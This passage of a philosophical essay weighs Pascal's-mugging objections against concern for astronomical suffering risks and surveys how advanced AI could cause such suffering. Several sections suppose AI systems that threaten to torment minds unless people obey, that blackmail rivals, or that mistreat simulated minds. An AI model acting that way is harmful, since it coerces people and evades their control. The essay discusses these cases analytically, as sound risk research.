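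The essay raises the concern that versions of the view that score goods and bads together may favour extinction. Those versions can also be oddly sensitive to tiny changes. If a million galaxies of bad things exactly balance a million galaxies of good things, adding one happy solar system changes the future from as good as extinction to mostly great.

Economic models of AI risk also often limit how good outcomes can be. The economist Charles Jones studies how much risk of extinction people should accept in return for faster growth from AI, and the answer depends heavily on whether the utility of consumption has a ceiling. Suppose today's consumption is 1, extinction has a value of 0, and a life with consumption C is worth 7 − 1/C. Life today is then worth 6, and no amount of growth can raise it above 7, so even unlimited wealth would justify at most a 1 in 7 chance of extinction. If a life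 is instead worth 6 + ln C, its value has no ceiling. A thousandfold increase in consumption would then justify a chance of about 53.5%.

A limit on how bad suffering can be makes people less cautious about AI, whereas a ceiling on consumption makes them more cautious. The first formula has no such limit for very poor lives, and rates a life with less than a seventh of today's consumption as worse than extinction. But it measures only how bad poverty is, not how bad a future with trillions of tormented minds would be.

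A person who is unsure which limits are correct also has to decide how to combine the different views. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a view with no limits, a view with both a ceiling and a floor, and a view with only a ceiling. Their safety-focused option has a 90% chance of a good but modest future, a 5% chance of the best future and a 5% chance of extinction. Their upside-focused option has a 70% chance of the best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia. If the dystopia is the worst feasible future, and the best future has a value of 1 and extinction a value of 0 on every view, the expected values are as follows.

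| View | Safety-focused option | Upside-focused option |
|---|---|---|
| No limits | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| Ceiling and floor | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| Ceiling only | 0.77 | −999.3 |
| Average of the three | 0.53 | −332.7 |

The view without a floor controls the average, although it has only a third of the credence. Szabo and colleagues found the same problem with weighting moral theories by credence. But the result depends on assuming that all three views agree about the difference between extinction and the best future. The essay considers that assumption implausible, because it would make the weight of a moral view depend on how large the reachable universe happens to be.

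If each view is scaled so that its values vary by the same amount across possible outcomes, the safety-focused option comes out slightly ahead. A third method matches the views in pairs. The view with no limits and the view with only a ceiling both count bads linearly, so the method treats each bad as equally bad on both. The two views with a ceiling value good futures in the same way, so the method matches them on those. The stakes are then highest on the view with no limits, and the upside-focused option comes out far better.

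## The view that extreme claims deserve much lower probabilities

Someone who finds a limit on badness implausible can instead assign much lower probabilities to extreme claims. If the probability of a torment falls at least as fast as its size rises, a mugger can't increase the expected disvalue of a threat by naming a larger torment. But a torment isn't less likely just because taking it seriously would lead to an absurd decision. People who take this view need an independent reason to think that claims of vast suffering are so unlikely.

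### Why simplicity is not enough

Solomonoff induction already penalises strange claims, because it halves the probability of a hypothesis for every extra bit in the program that expresses it. A 20-bit hypothesis starts at about one in a million. In *Pascal's Muggle* (2013), Yudkowsky applies this penalty to a stranger who offers to save 10¹⁰⁰ lives by magic. The penalty cancels the stakes once the hypothesis takes about 332 bits, since 2³³² is roughly 10¹⁰⁰. A full description of the magician, his motives and the laws of his home universe could plausibly be that long. The penalty could also cancel the 1,000 quadrillion (10¹⁸) days promised by Bostrom's mugger.

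But the penalty fails for a googolplex, which is a 1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros, just as it does for 3^^^^3, because a very short program can generate either number.

The problem arises even without a mugger. De Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, considers an agent that gives some probability to every environment a computer could simulate, with simpler ones more likely. If the agent's utility function is computable, unbounded and depends only on what the agent perceives, the agent can't use expected utility to choose between policies.

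*Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007) contains a simpler version of the proof, which we can put in terms of torment. A program of *n* bits has a probability of very roughly 1 in 2ⁿ. The largest number that an *n*-bit program can print before stopping eventually outgrows every computable function of *n*. So if for each *n* there is a hypothesis on which an action leads to that many years of torment, the torment grows much faster than the probability shrinks, and the expected total doesn't converge. Making long programs even less probable doesn't help, because the proof works for any probabilities that stay above some positive computable function.

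De Blanc lists several ways to avoid this problem, and a bounded utility function may be the simplest. Another is an uncomputable utility function, such as one that values a sequence of perceptions by the length of the shortest program that produces it. That length has no upper limit, but an *n*-bit hypothesis can't produce a sequence much more complex than itself, so the expected value is finite. It would be a very odd measure of suffering, since making a trillion copies of a tormented mind adds only about 40 bits to the description.

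De Blanc also points out that the theorem doesn't cover utility functions that depend on more than the agent's own perceptions. This matters for suffering risks because people who worry about tormented minds in other galaxies care about something they will never perceive. He thinks the argument might extend to some of these cases but doesn't prove it.

A related condition appears in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which gives a general utility function to AIXI, an idealised agent that weighs computable environments by their simplicity. The paper guarantees that a best policy exists by requiring the function to be continuous, which roughly means that events far enough in the future make little difference. Without this, an agent might always do better by delaying some action one more step, even though it should take the action eventually. If the agent has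 finitely many possible actions and observations at each step, any continuous utility function is also bounded, so the condition also rules out unlimited torment.

### A penalty for influence

The economist Robin Hanson suggested a different basis for the penalty. Very few people can decide the fate of an enormous number of others. If a world contains N people, and at most ten of them can share responsibility for what happens to everyone, a person picked at random has at most a 10 in N chance of being one of them. Yudkowsky calls this a "leverage penalty". The chance falls as 1/N while the stakes rise as N, so a mugger can't increase the expected loss by claiming more victims.

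This reasoning is about how rare influential positions are, so it applies whether the harm is threatened or accidental. But it lowers only the probability that a particular person can affect the outcome. Suppose Ines works at an AI company and thinks her decision will determine whether digital minds suffer 10³⁰ centuries of torment. The reasoning gives her grounds to doubt that the torment depends on her, but not to doubt that somebody will cause it.

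She may have enough evidence to overcome that doubt. Yudkowsky considers a future of 10⁸⁰ centuries of life whose fate depends on the roughly 100 billion humans who have lived so far. Under this penalty, the chance of being one of those humans is about 10⁻⁶⁸. Overcoming those odds takes only about 226 bits of evidence, and our eyes send the brain about a million bits a second. Looking around a room gives a person experiences that almost only early humans would have. For Ines's 10³⁰ centuries, the same calculation gives odds of about 10⁻¹⁸, or 60 bits. She also has to believe that she is unusually influential for a human, but her job is good evidence of that.

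The leverage penalty barely lowers the probability of any torment that could fit into the known universe. If many simulations of early Earth exist, Ines has less reason to think that she is one of the original humans, and her expected influence falls, though Yudkowsky notes that it could still be large.

For much larger numbers, the penalty has the opposite fault of being too strong for any evidence to overcome. In Yudkowsky's story, the mugger opens a gap in the sky, and the mugger's target still refuses to believe that five dollars could save a googolplex lives. Later, a colleague finds simple equations that perfectly explain dark energy. The equations imply that our descendants could create a googolplex people, so the target rejects them too. Yudkowsky calls such a person a Pascal's Muggle.

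A less stubborn way to apply the penalty is to let evidence raise the probability. If the fire in the sky is a billion times more likely when the mugger is telling the truth than when the mugger is lying, the probability rises from 1/N to a billion/N. Multiplied by N lives, that is an expected billion lives for five dollars, so it makes sense to pay. The decision then depends on the strength of the evidence and not on the number the mugger names. Yudkowsky finds this a bit suspicious, since the person pays while remaining almost certain that the mugger is lying. He says that if the sky really did split open, he would question how he had arrived at such a low probability.

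The leverage penalty is also not enough on its own. If the probability of saving N lives is exactly 1/N, paying the mugger five dollars saves one life on average, so it is still worth paying without any evidence. And N can take infinitely many values, each of which adds one expected life, so the total has no limit. Yudkowsky therefore combines the leverage penalty with the simplicity penalty.

It also matters what N counts. A penalty on the number of victims would not cover a threat to torture Ines alone for a googolplex years. If N counts moments of experience, the penalty does cover it, because to believe the threat she would have to believe that she is in the tiny fraction of her moments that come before the torture starts.

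### Pulling estimates towards ordinary experience

GiveWell's *Why We Can’t Take Expected Value Estimates Literally (Even When They’re Unbiased)*, by the charity evaluator's co-founder Holden Karnofsky, starts from the unreliability of the estimates themselves. In his example, one restaurant has three online reviews averaging 5 stars, and another has 200 averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the second rating more. Karnofsky describes a beer-rating site that adds ten imaginary reviews at the site's average of 3.66. By that formula, the first restaurant scores about 3.97 and the second about 4.70.

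*Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity*, a reply to him, explains that his method treats an estimate as a noisy measurement of the true value. He combines the estimate with a *prior*, which is what a person would expect before seeing it. If both follow a bell curve, the adjusted value is a weighted average of the two. Each one's weight is 1 divided by the square of its standard deviation, which measures how far values typically fall from the center of the curve.

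Suppose that the value of ordinary actions has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Someone then claims that an action is worth X, but the estimate is so rough that the truth could easily be 0 or 2X, so its standard deviation is X. The prior gets a weight of 1 and the estimate a weight of 1/X², so the adjusted value is

(X × 1/X²) / (1 + 1/X²) = X/(X² + 1).

| Claimed value (X) | Adjusted value |
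|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.099 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000001 |

Once X exceeds 1, larger claims carry less weight. Karnofsky thinks this fits common sense, because a threat to harm one person should carry more weight than a threat to harm 100. He also argues that assuming the estimate has a 99.99% chance of being completely wrong isn't enough, because the expected value from the remaining 0.01% chance still grows with X.

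The result depends on the shape of the prior. Under a bell curve, an action 100 standard deviations from the average has a probability of less than 1 in 10²⁰⁰⁰. An order to launch nuclear weapons is surely more extreme than that compared with ordinary decisions, and some people are in a position to give one. Under a Cauchy distribution, which has a much fatter tail, outcomes ten times as extreme are only about ten times rarer. The adjusted value then levels off at about 0.95 as X grows, and with a still fatter tail it rises without limit. So the method defeats a mugger's argument only if the prior makes extreme outcomes rare enough.

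Experience doesn't clearly provide such a prior for AI. Karnofsky admits that the choice of comparison group is debatable even for charities, and that he relies more on intuition than on a formula. Warnings of mass torment count for almost nothing if we compare building a new kind of mind to an ordinary business decision, but the range of plausible effects is far wider if we compare it to the invention of farming or nuclear weapons. The adjustment also corrects a single rough estimate of an action's value, so someone who has already spread their belief over many possible outcomes to account for their own ignorance would adjust twice by applying it.

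Uncertainty about a model can also be a reason to *raise* a very low probability. GiveWell's *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* sets out the reasoning that, because any model could be flawed, putting a debatable claim below one in a million takes great confidence. If Ines followed this for every claim about torment, she would be back where she started, because a large enough torment outweighs odds of one in a million. Yudkowsky replies that nobody can treat every claim this way. A mugger could make a billion incompatible threats, each naming a different number of victims. If each had a probability of one in a million, the probabilities would add up to 1,000, when they can't total more than 1. People therefore need some reason to take a particular claim seriously before they worry about being overconfident in rejecting it.

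### Opposite possibilities that cancel

*How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger* (Hiller and Hasan, 2023) continues Bostrom's dialogue. Pascal tries to avoid paying by making the probability of a reward fall as the reward grows. He gives x days of bliss a probability of 1/(1,000,000 × (x + 1,000)), so the expected value of any offer is less than a millionth of a day of bliss. The mugger then introduces his Boss, who has arranged for 2ˣ other muggers to silently promise the same reward, and the expected total again grows without limit. When Pascal switches to a function that makes the probability fall much faster, the mugger asks why he didn't choose it in the first place. Pascal admits that his only reason is to avoid the result.

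A stranger in the alley suggests a better defence, which resembles the "many gods" reply to Pascal's wager. For all Pascal knows, another visitor from the mugger's dimension will give him the same 1,000 quadrillion days *because* he kept his wallet. The mugger has drawn attention to one remote possibility, but there are just as many in which Pascal is rewarded for not paying. If every remote reward for paying is matched by an equally large and equally probable reward for not paying, Pascal can ignore both and keep his money.

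Hiller and Hasan stress that some tiny chances still count, because a possibility cancels when an opposite possibility offsets it, not because it is improbable. One drive in a car has a slight chance of making the world worse through its emissions and a slight chance of making it better, but the first is more likely, so Pascal shouldn't ignore it. Similarly, the mugger is extremely unlikely to knock him out at any particular quadrillionth of a second, but stepping away makes this less likely at every such moment, so these possibilities don't cancel.

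Whether possibilities of AI torment cancel out depends on how specific the story is. Suppose someone claims that a godlike being will torment a googolplex minds if humanity builds advanced AI. It seems just as likely that such a being would do so if humanity *didn't* build it, so the two possibilities cancel. Torment that people cause by carelessly running huge numbers of sentient programs doesn't cancel in this way. It requires advanced computing and software that can suffer, and there are causal reasons to think that some policies make it more likely than others. This argument doesn't require any single scenario to be probable, as long as one policy makes them all less likely.

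That still doesn't settle which policy is safer, since a pause could make careless work less likely or more likely. Hiller and Hasan say that Pascal can treat the two sets as equal if he has no reason to assign more expected value to one. But people who worry about AI have reasons on both sides and don't know how strong those reasons are, and it isn't obvious that this should count as equality. Hiller and Hasan think that at least some tiny risks to people in the far future cancel, though they don't argue for it in detail.

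Yudkowsky rejects this kind of reply because the two possibilities would have to balance almost perfectly. The stranger's promise to save people is at least slightly better evidence that he will save them than that he will kill them. When the stakes are large enough, even a tiny difference determines the decision, as it did in the earlier choice between building and pausing. Hiller and Hasan could say that nobody can detect a difference that small, but someone who maximises expected value still has to act on their best guess.

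### Unlikely and outlandish

A cruder policy is to ignore very small probabilities. Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested this in a 1714 letter. More recently, the philosopher Bradley Monton has defended it, and Nicholas Smith has argued that it is permitted but not required. Beckstead and Thomas point out that any outcome can be divided into many slightly different versions, each unlikely enough to ignore. They repair the rule by having it ignore the extreme ends of a gamble, except to break ties. In the case of suffering, it ignores the worst outcomes if their combined probability is below some threshold. But if the threshold is one in a million, any chance below it of 10⁸⁰ person-years of torment counts as no worse than any chance above it of a single person-year, however close the two probabilities are. Beckstead and Thomas consider this untenable.

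In the unpublished draft *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger*, Kaczmarek argues that probability is the wrong test. In his "Mugger" case, a shifty man asks for pocket change and promises to use a magic spell to save a quadrillion people in another dimension. In "Moonshot", a warlord is withholding medicine that would save millions of children. She asks for the same pocket change and says she will hand over the medicine if snow is falling on Los Angeles at sunrise a week from now. Even if the two offers have the same expected value, Kaczmarek would refuse the man's and accept the warlord's.

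Kaczmarek explains the difference by asking how much people would have to change their picture of the world if each promise came true. Snow in Los Angeles would be surprising, but it would fit what we know about the weather. If the spell worked, we would have to abandon much of what we know about nature. Kaczmarek calls an outcome "outlandish" if it occurs only in models of the world that a person hardly believes, and thinks people may ignore such outcomes.

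He arrived at this definition after rejecting a simpler one, which would ignore any outcome far removed from our best model. Suppose physicists are evenly split between two theories of gravity, and a device in someone's garage would destroy the world if one of them is true and do nothing if the other is. Switching on the device would be reckless, even though destroying the world may be wildly inconsistent with one theory. So Kaczmarek's rule also takes into account how strongly a person believes the models in which the outcome occurs.

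Digital torment looks closer to Moonshot than to Mugger. It wouldn't break any known law of nature and, as Daniel noted, few current views in the philosophy of mind rule out sentient software in principle. Someone could still call it outlandish, but only if they gave almost no credence to the views that allow it. Kaczmarek's rule lets people ignore torment on a scale that physics doesn't allow, such as a googolplex victims, so they can dismiss the threat from Yudkowsky's stranger. It doesn't let them ignore the vast amounts of torment that physics may allow.

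Kaczmarek acknowledges a problem with allowing, but not requiring, people to ignore outlandish outcomes. Suppose someone must choose between two equally unlikely magical threats, one twice as bad as the other. They could ignore the worse threat, count the milder one, and so choose to face the worse one. He notes that requiring people to ignore both would avoid this, but he is inclined to let people take a chance on fantastic outcomes if they want to.

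### Threats and accidents

People make threats to get something, so a mugger's demand is evidence about whether he has the powers he claims. Hiller and Hasan observe that a being with unlimited powers would hardly need Pascal's wallet. Suppose the prior chance that a stranger has such powers is one in a trillion. If someone with those powers is a thousand times less likely to mug Pascal than an ordinary person is, the mugging lowers the chance to about one in a quadrillion. So contrary to what Bostrom and Yudkowsky suggested, hearing the claim should make Pascal less inclined to believe it.

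This argument helps most when the claim is absurd. A criminal group with a large data centre might well need money, so if it threatened to torment digital minds, its demand wouldn't be evidence that it was bluffing. The mugger can also get around the argument by naming a larger number, unless more powerful beings are proportionally less likely to ask for wallets.

If Jonas always pays, more people will threaten him, whereas they would have no reason to if they knew he always refused. So he should compare policies instead of looking at one threat at a time. Suppose he gets 1,000 threats if he is known to pay, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being carried out anyway. That makes 0.1 acts of torment on average. If he is known to refuse, he gets only ten threats, and if each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being carried out, the average is 0.01. Refusing is then better however bad the torment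 is, and he keeps his money.

But if one in 50 of the people he refuses carries out the threat, the average is 0.2. Paying is then better if the torment is bad enough, because with unlimited stakes the money hardly matters compared with how much torment each policy leads to. Refusal works best against people who make threats for gain and know about the policy. It doesn't deter someone who wants to torment minds anyway, and a few people may follow through to make their next threat more convincing.

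In *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell 2022), Pascal's friend Arnauld advises him to allow for errors in his judgement of expected utility, and the two discuss how far this will help him plan to avoid future muggings. A plan is useful only if Pascal keeps to it, and an expected-value maximiser who meets a new mugger may see a reason to break it.

This reasoning about incentives doesn't apply to torment that nobody intends. If a company runs billions of research simulations without realising that they can suffer, nobody is using the suffering as a threat. Paying to check whether the simulations are sentient doesn't encourage accidents the way paying a mugger encourages muggings. So a person can consistently refuse every threat to torment digital minds and still spend a lot on preventing accidental torment. If an AI system threatened to torment minds unless people obeyed it, people would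 have reason to refuse. They would also have reason, beforehand, to keep such a system from controlling enough computers to carry out the threat.

Someone who warns about an accidental harm may still have something to gain from the warning. Karnofsky points out that if donors followed the highest estimates, charities would have every incentive to claim to be working on the programmes with the highest expected value, and to hide details that might lower the estimate. He therefore wants more evidence when someone asks more of him. That is a reason to examine a warning about AI torment without relying on the person who gives it, but it is not evidence that the accident is unlikely, since someone who benefits from a warning can still be right.

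## The view that the chance of vast suffering is not tiny

Many people who work on suffering risks agree that Pascal should refuse the mugger. They think their own situation is different because, in their view, the chance of vast suffering is not tiny.

The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Non-Negligible* grants that Pascal can arguably refuse the mugger by ignoring extremely small probabilities, but argues that the probability of an s-risk, even if low, is not low enough to ignore.

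The view that the chance of vast suffering is not tiny is a claim about what might happen, so people can accept it whether or not they think badness has a limit. In an expected-value calculation, a 1% chance of an outcome more than 100 times as bad as a sure loss outweighs that loss, so the argument does not require unlimited suffering.

### One in a million

Gregory Lewis, who works on reducing existential risks, sometimes hears people say that working on a 1 in 1,000 risk means falling for Pascal's wager. In response, *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* gives rough estimates of much smaller risks that people already guard against.

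| Event | Rough probability | What people do about it |
|---|---|---|
| An engine fails during an airline flight | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | Build aircraft that can land on the other engine, and train pilots in simulators |
| An engine failure causes a fatal crash | At most 1 in a million flights | The same |
| A building collapses | 1 in a million per year, or less | Check designs and inspect structures |
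| A "planet killer" asteroid hits Earth | 1 in a million to 1 in 10 million per century | Track asteroids and test ways to avoid a collision |
| Someone is badly hurt crossing a road once without looking | About 8 in a million | Look both ways |

Voting is similar. In an election with N voters, the chance of casting the deciding vote is between 1/N and 10/N, so it is below one in a million when N is well over ten million. Many people still think voting is worthwhile, because a better government would benefit everyone in the country.

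Lewis concludes that worries about Pascal's mugging are out of place when a probability is one in a million or higher. He considers 1 in 10 billion "reasonably pascalian" and allows that different rules might apply at 1 in 10⁶⁰. He also concedes that people may spend too much on airline safety or asteroid tracking, but a low probability alone doesn't show that the benefits fail to justify the costs.

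Whether a risk meets a threshold of this kind depends on how people divide it up. Crossing a road once without looking adds about 8 in a million to the chance of a serious injury. Someone who did it every day for 70 years would have nearly a one in five chance of being seriously injured. Lewis therefore suggests that the charge should not apply to a risk that reaches one in a million on at least one reasonable way of dividing it.

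For s-risks, it matters a great deal whether we consider one person's effect or a group's. Suppose the chance of vast suffering is 1%, and one researcher's career would reduce it by a ten-millionth of its value. The chance that the career prevents the suffering is then one in a billion, well below Lewis's threshold. If 10,000 people each achieve the same reduction, the chance that they prevent it together is 1 in 100,000, which is above the threshold. Lewis compares this work to safety engineering, where one inspection hardly changes the chance of a disaster but people still praise careful inspectors. An individual could object that the other 9,999 will do their work anyway, so only the one-in-a-billion chance is relevant to their own choice.

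Lewis's figures are small, but they are based on engineers' counts of engine failures and astronomers' tracking of asteroids. Nobody can count past cases of digital torment, so people who think its probability is above one in a million need another kind of argument.

### Four reasons

The Center for Reducing Suffering offers four reasons to think the chance of vast suffering is not tiny. One is that vast suffering could come about in many independent ways. Learning that digital minds are impossible, for example, would not directly reduce the danger of animal farming on a cosmic scale or of a permanent authoritarian regime.

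Another reason is that the causes are familiar. Tyrants have tortured people on purpose, farmers keep animals in misery because it is cheap, and wild animals have starved and eaten each other for hundreds of millions of years. Vast suffering could result from the same causes on a larger scale.

The Center also points to technology, which creates new ways to cause harm and makes old ones more powerful. Before the twentieth century, nobody could have pictured radiation burns or a city destroyed in seconds. Some routes to vast suffering may depend on inventions that nobody has thought of yet.

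The last reason is that the future population could be very large. Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, cite an estimate that a single star could support 10²⁵ minds. If one in a billion of them lived in torment, there would be 10¹⁶ victims, about 100,000 for every human who has ever lived. Because an s-risk is defined by comparison with Earth's past suffering, a larger population means that a smaller share of it has to suffer for the outcome to count as one.

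Of these reasons, familiar causes and new technology make it more believable that something could go wrong, while a larger population mostly makes the result worse if it does. Only the argument from many paths is about how probabilities combine.

### Adding up unlikely paths

Suppose there are ten ways for vast suffering to come about, each with a 1% chance. If they are independent, the chance that none happens is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90.4%, so the chance that at least one happens is about 9.6%.

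The total is lower if the paths share a premise. Suppose all ten require software that can suffer but are otherwise independent. In every row below, each path still has a 1% chance overall.

| Chance that software can suffer | Chance of each path if it can | Chance of at least one path |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2% | 9.1% |
| 10% | 10% | 6.5% |
| 2% | 50% | 2.0% |
| 1% | 100% | 1.0% |

The total can never be higher than the chance that the shared premise is true. In the bottom row, either all ten paths happen or none does, so the total is the same as the chance of any one path.

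Only some of the paths on the Center's list depend on software being able to suffer. Suppose seven of the ten need sentient software, which has a 10% chance of being possible, and the other three involve only humans and animals. The total chance is then about 8%. If scientists proved that software can't suffer, it would fall to about 3%, which supports the Center's claim that s-risks don't all depend on the same assumption.

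Besides sharing a premise, the paths to vast suffering can also be correlated because they depend on the values of a single AI. Sotala and Gloor point out that a superintelligent AI in sole control of the world could prevent almost any outcome, so it could block most of the paths if it had good values, but could make several possible if it was indifferent to suffering.

Adding paths also does little when each one is extremely unlikely. Ten independent paths with a chance of one in a trillion each have a combined chance of about one in 100 billion, and reaching one in a million would take about a million such paths. So the argument works only if some paths are not extremely unlikely.

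Each path also has several steps, and their probabilities multiply. Suppose there is a 50% chance that software can suffer, a 20% chance that people then run it in enormous numbers, a 20% chance that they don't protect it, and a 5% chance that enough of it suffers severely. The chance of all four is 1 in 1,000. These steps are invented, but anyone estimating a path's probability has to consider similar ones.

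### Byproducts, cruelty and nature

Baumann (2018), in *A typology of s-risks*, sorts s-risks by cause. *Incidental* s-risks arise when suffering is a byproduct of pursuing another goal. A factory farm is the standard small-scale example, since nobody runs one to hurt animals. Baumann doesn't count today's farms as an s-risk, because an s-risk would have to exceed current suffering by several orders of magnitude. Sentient software could also suffer incidentally if pain made it more productive, if researchers ran experiments on simulated minds, or if people built violent games whose characters could feel.

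*Agential* s-risks arise when someone wants to cause harm, for example out of sadism, hatred of another group or a desire for revenge. In an escalating war, one side might also threaten terrible suffering to make the other give in.

*Natural* s-risks, such as wild-animal suffering on many planets, involve no powerful agent. Baumann thinks these are generally the least worrying, because astronomers have found no sign of alien life and he sees little reason to expect a new natural source of suffering. If humans spread wild animals to other planets, he would class the resulting suffering as incidental.

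He offers his examples as informed guesses and says they might make up only a small fraction of all s-risks. People in the Middle Ages could not have foreseen the atomic bomb, and the worst future dangers may be just as hard to foresee. That is a reason not to treat a list of unlikely scenarios as the whole risk. But it doesn't show how likely vast suffering is, since there may also be unknown ways to prevent it.

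Past cruelty is also weaker evidence of future suffering than it first seems. Sotala and Gloor cite a counterargument by the writer Ben West, that people are generally "not evil, just lazy". Factory farms exist because they are the cheapest way to produce meat. If growing meat from cells became cheaper, people would abandon the farms out of the same laziness, much as machines reduced the demand for forced labour. West grants that efficiency could also lead to suffering, such as in games with sentient characters. The risk therefore depends on whether the cheapest way of doing things in the future will involve minds that suffer.

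### The routes through AI, as of 2017

Sotala and Gloor, then at the Foundational Research Institute in Berlin, tried to answer that question for superintelligent AI. They described three ways it could cause vast suffering.

The first is through *suffering subroutines*, parts of a larger system that can themselves suffer. Pain evolved to control animals' behaviour, so it may be the simplest way to do that. An AI that needed millions of worker robots or helper programs might therefore build them to feel pain, and it would have no motive to spare them if it didn't care about suffering.

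Even an AI that cared about suffering might build robots that feel pain. Sotala and Gloor cite Bostrom's estimate that each second of delay in settling space means losing 10¹⁴ potential lives. If designing painless robots took one extra day, the delay would lose nearly 10¹⁹ potential lives. An AI with classical utilitarian goals, which counts a lost happy life as a serious loss, might decide not to wait.

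Another route is *mind crime*, in which an AI creates sentient simulations and mistreats them. It might simulate people to study human psychology and then delete them, or rerun the evolution of life on Earth, with all the animal suffering that involved. Sotala and Gloor also imagine a superintelligence whose makers tell it to give every living person a planet or galaxy, with no rules about what happens there. If only one in a million of eight billion people used theirs for cruelty, there would be 8,000 such places.

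The remaining route is *flawed realization*, in which an AI has nearly the right values but the error is disastrous. Some Victorian doctors opposed anaesthesia in childbirth because they feared it would cause improper dreams. An AI that learned its values from history might give such ideas more weight than preventing pain.

Sotala and Gloor claim that suffering risks are comparable to extinction in severity and probability, but they don't give a number for either. Their evidence for the probability is these mechanisms, historical analogies and some psychology, such as findings that bad events affect people more strongly than good ones. They reason that competition pushes societies in more or less random directions, and that random changes are usually bad for the things people value.

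They also report an objection from the researcher Carl Shulman that if future civilisations spend resources on producing as much pleasure or pain as possible, and good intentions are even slightly more common than bad ones, the total will contain more pleasure than pain. That would make it less likely that suffering outweighs happiness overall, but it wouldn't rule out an s-risk. A future with a trillion tormented minds and two trillion blissful ones contains more happiness than suffering on a simple count, but the suffering could still be vast. Sotala and Gloor also note that someone able to create optimised suffering could use the threat of it to blackmail anyone who cares about it.

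All three routes depend on software being able to suffer, which they call a major question mark. If simple algorithms can suffer, an indifferent AI would probably run huge numbers of them by accident. If suffering requires something special, such as a particular kind of self-model, the AI would run fewer algorithms that suffer.

### Near misses, conflict and cruel leaders

Sotala and Gloor mention that an AI built to maximise human values could, through a small error, minimise them instead. Brian Tomasik develops this idea in an essay about "near misses" on his website, Reducing Suffering. An AI that almost shared human values might create enormous numbers of creatures like us and get something important wrong, whereas an AI that cared only about making paperclips would have no particular interest in minds.

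His extreme case is SignFlip, in which an error puts a minus sign in front of everything humans value and the AI fills the galaxies with torment. He calls it a toy example and hopes it is unrealistic, since engineers could guard against it with error-correcting memory and independent checks. He considers MisconfiguredMinds slightly more realistic. In this case, people ask an AI to create as many happy beings as possible, but it misunderstands happiness and creates beings with severe mental illness.

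The risk of a near miss would be about zero if nobody tried to align AI with human values and zero if alignment succeeded completely, so it peaks somewhere in between. Tomasik doesn't know which side of the peak we are on, so he can't say whether a little more alignment research raises or lowers the risk. He also thinks it isn't obvious that near misses would cause more suffering overall than an AI with no interest in human values, since such an AI might torment simulated people if that was useful.

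Tomasik gives a calculation, which he calls simplistic, that assumes the future will by default contain a millionth of the suffering that is physically possible. An AI that learns to oppose suffering can at best remove that millionth. If there is more than a one-in-a-million chance that a sign flip then produces the maximum, teaching the AI to oppose suffering makes things worse in expectation. The millionth is an illustration, not an estimate. The calculation also relies on a small chance of an enormous harm, so it isn't evidence that vast suffering is likely.

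Conflict is a different danger because the suffering would be deliberate. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* includes intentional harm by intelligent beings that control many resources among the risks it covers, and a powerful AI could be such a being. It might create suffering minds, or threaten to, in order to force a concession from a rival that cares about suffering. Sotala and Gloor point out that if engineers gave an AI a backup goal of reducing suffering in case its main goal failed, they could make it a better target for this kind of threat.

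Humans could cause the harm themselves. Baumann cites Hitler and Stalin as examples of how much worse things become when people with malevolent traits gain power. Knutsson summarises 2020 work by David Althaus and Baumann on leaders who score high in Machiavellianism, narcissism, psychopathy and sadism. Althaus and Baumann propose, among other things, political reforms to keep such people from power and, more controversially, genetic selection against the traits. Advanced AI could matter here because a ruler with obedient machines would depend less on soldiers and officials who might refuse an order.

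*The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance* (Leighton and Veldran, 2026) adds a case in which nobody is cruel and the engineers make no technical mistake. An AI might follow our present values faithfully and make them permanent, including our willingness to keep animals in factory farms. It could then expand factory farming, or create suffering software as a byproduct of something else. Technical alignment doesn't prevent this, because the fault lies in the values. But the paper's table lists possible scenarios without estimating how likely each one is, and some entries, such as unemployment and addictive products, are serious harms that fall far short of an s-risk.

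### Whether software could suffer

Most of these AI routes would be impossible if software could not suffer. No accepted test shows whether it can, and the best recent figures come from asking experts. For *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 people, including researchers on digital minds, AI specialists, philosophers and professional forecasters, in February and March 2025. They defined a digital mind as a computer system capable of subjective experience, and asked participants to consider only digital minds that could be benefited or harmed at least roughly as much as a human can.

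The median participant put the chance that such minds are possible in principle at 90%, and the chance that someone will ever create one at 73%. The median estimates were 20% by 2030, 50% by 2050 and 65% by 2100. Assuming that the first digital mind is a machine-learning system created by 2040, the median participant expected digital minds to have, together, as much capacity for welfare as a billion humans within five years of the first one.

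Caviola and Saad warn that they probably recruited too many people who think digital minds are likely or important. They also cite a larger and more representative 2025 survey by Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, in which the median AI researcher and the median member of the US public both gave 2050 as the year by which there is a 50% chance of AI with subjective experience. So the timing in the smaller survey isn't just a result of its unusual sample. But people in both surveys could give similar dates without having good evidence, because nobody knows how to test whether an AI has subjective experience.

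Asking the systems whether they suffer wouldn't settle the matter, because a language model learns from human writing, which is full of descriptions of pain, and could describe pain without feeling any. Participants expected a minority of AI systems without experience to consistently claim to have it, and a minority of digital minds to consistently deny having it. In a very large population, even a small minority would produce many mistaken reports.

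According to Caviola and Saad, the AI company Anthropic has assessed the welfare of one of its models and started a research programme on model welfare. In 2025, they knew of no other leading AI company that had publicly acknowledged that current development might lead to digital minds, and of no government with a plan for them. A welfare assessment shows that a company takes the possibility of suffering seriously, but it doesn't show that the model can suffer.

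Even if software can have experiences, it would not necessarily suffer. Participants who expected digital minds to have good lives pointed out that engineers could design them to be happy, that happier systems might be more productive, and that digital minds might be able to alter themselves to avoid distress. Those who expected bad lives mentioned painful training, monotonous work, and users who treat sentient systems as tools.

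Survey participants also estimated what proportion of digital minds humans would create on purpose. The median answer was 37%, but one large group expected almost none and another expected most or all. If most digital minds arise by accident, their makers may not look for signs of suffering. Participants expected the public to underestimate how much digital minds could be helped or harmed.

### Published estimates

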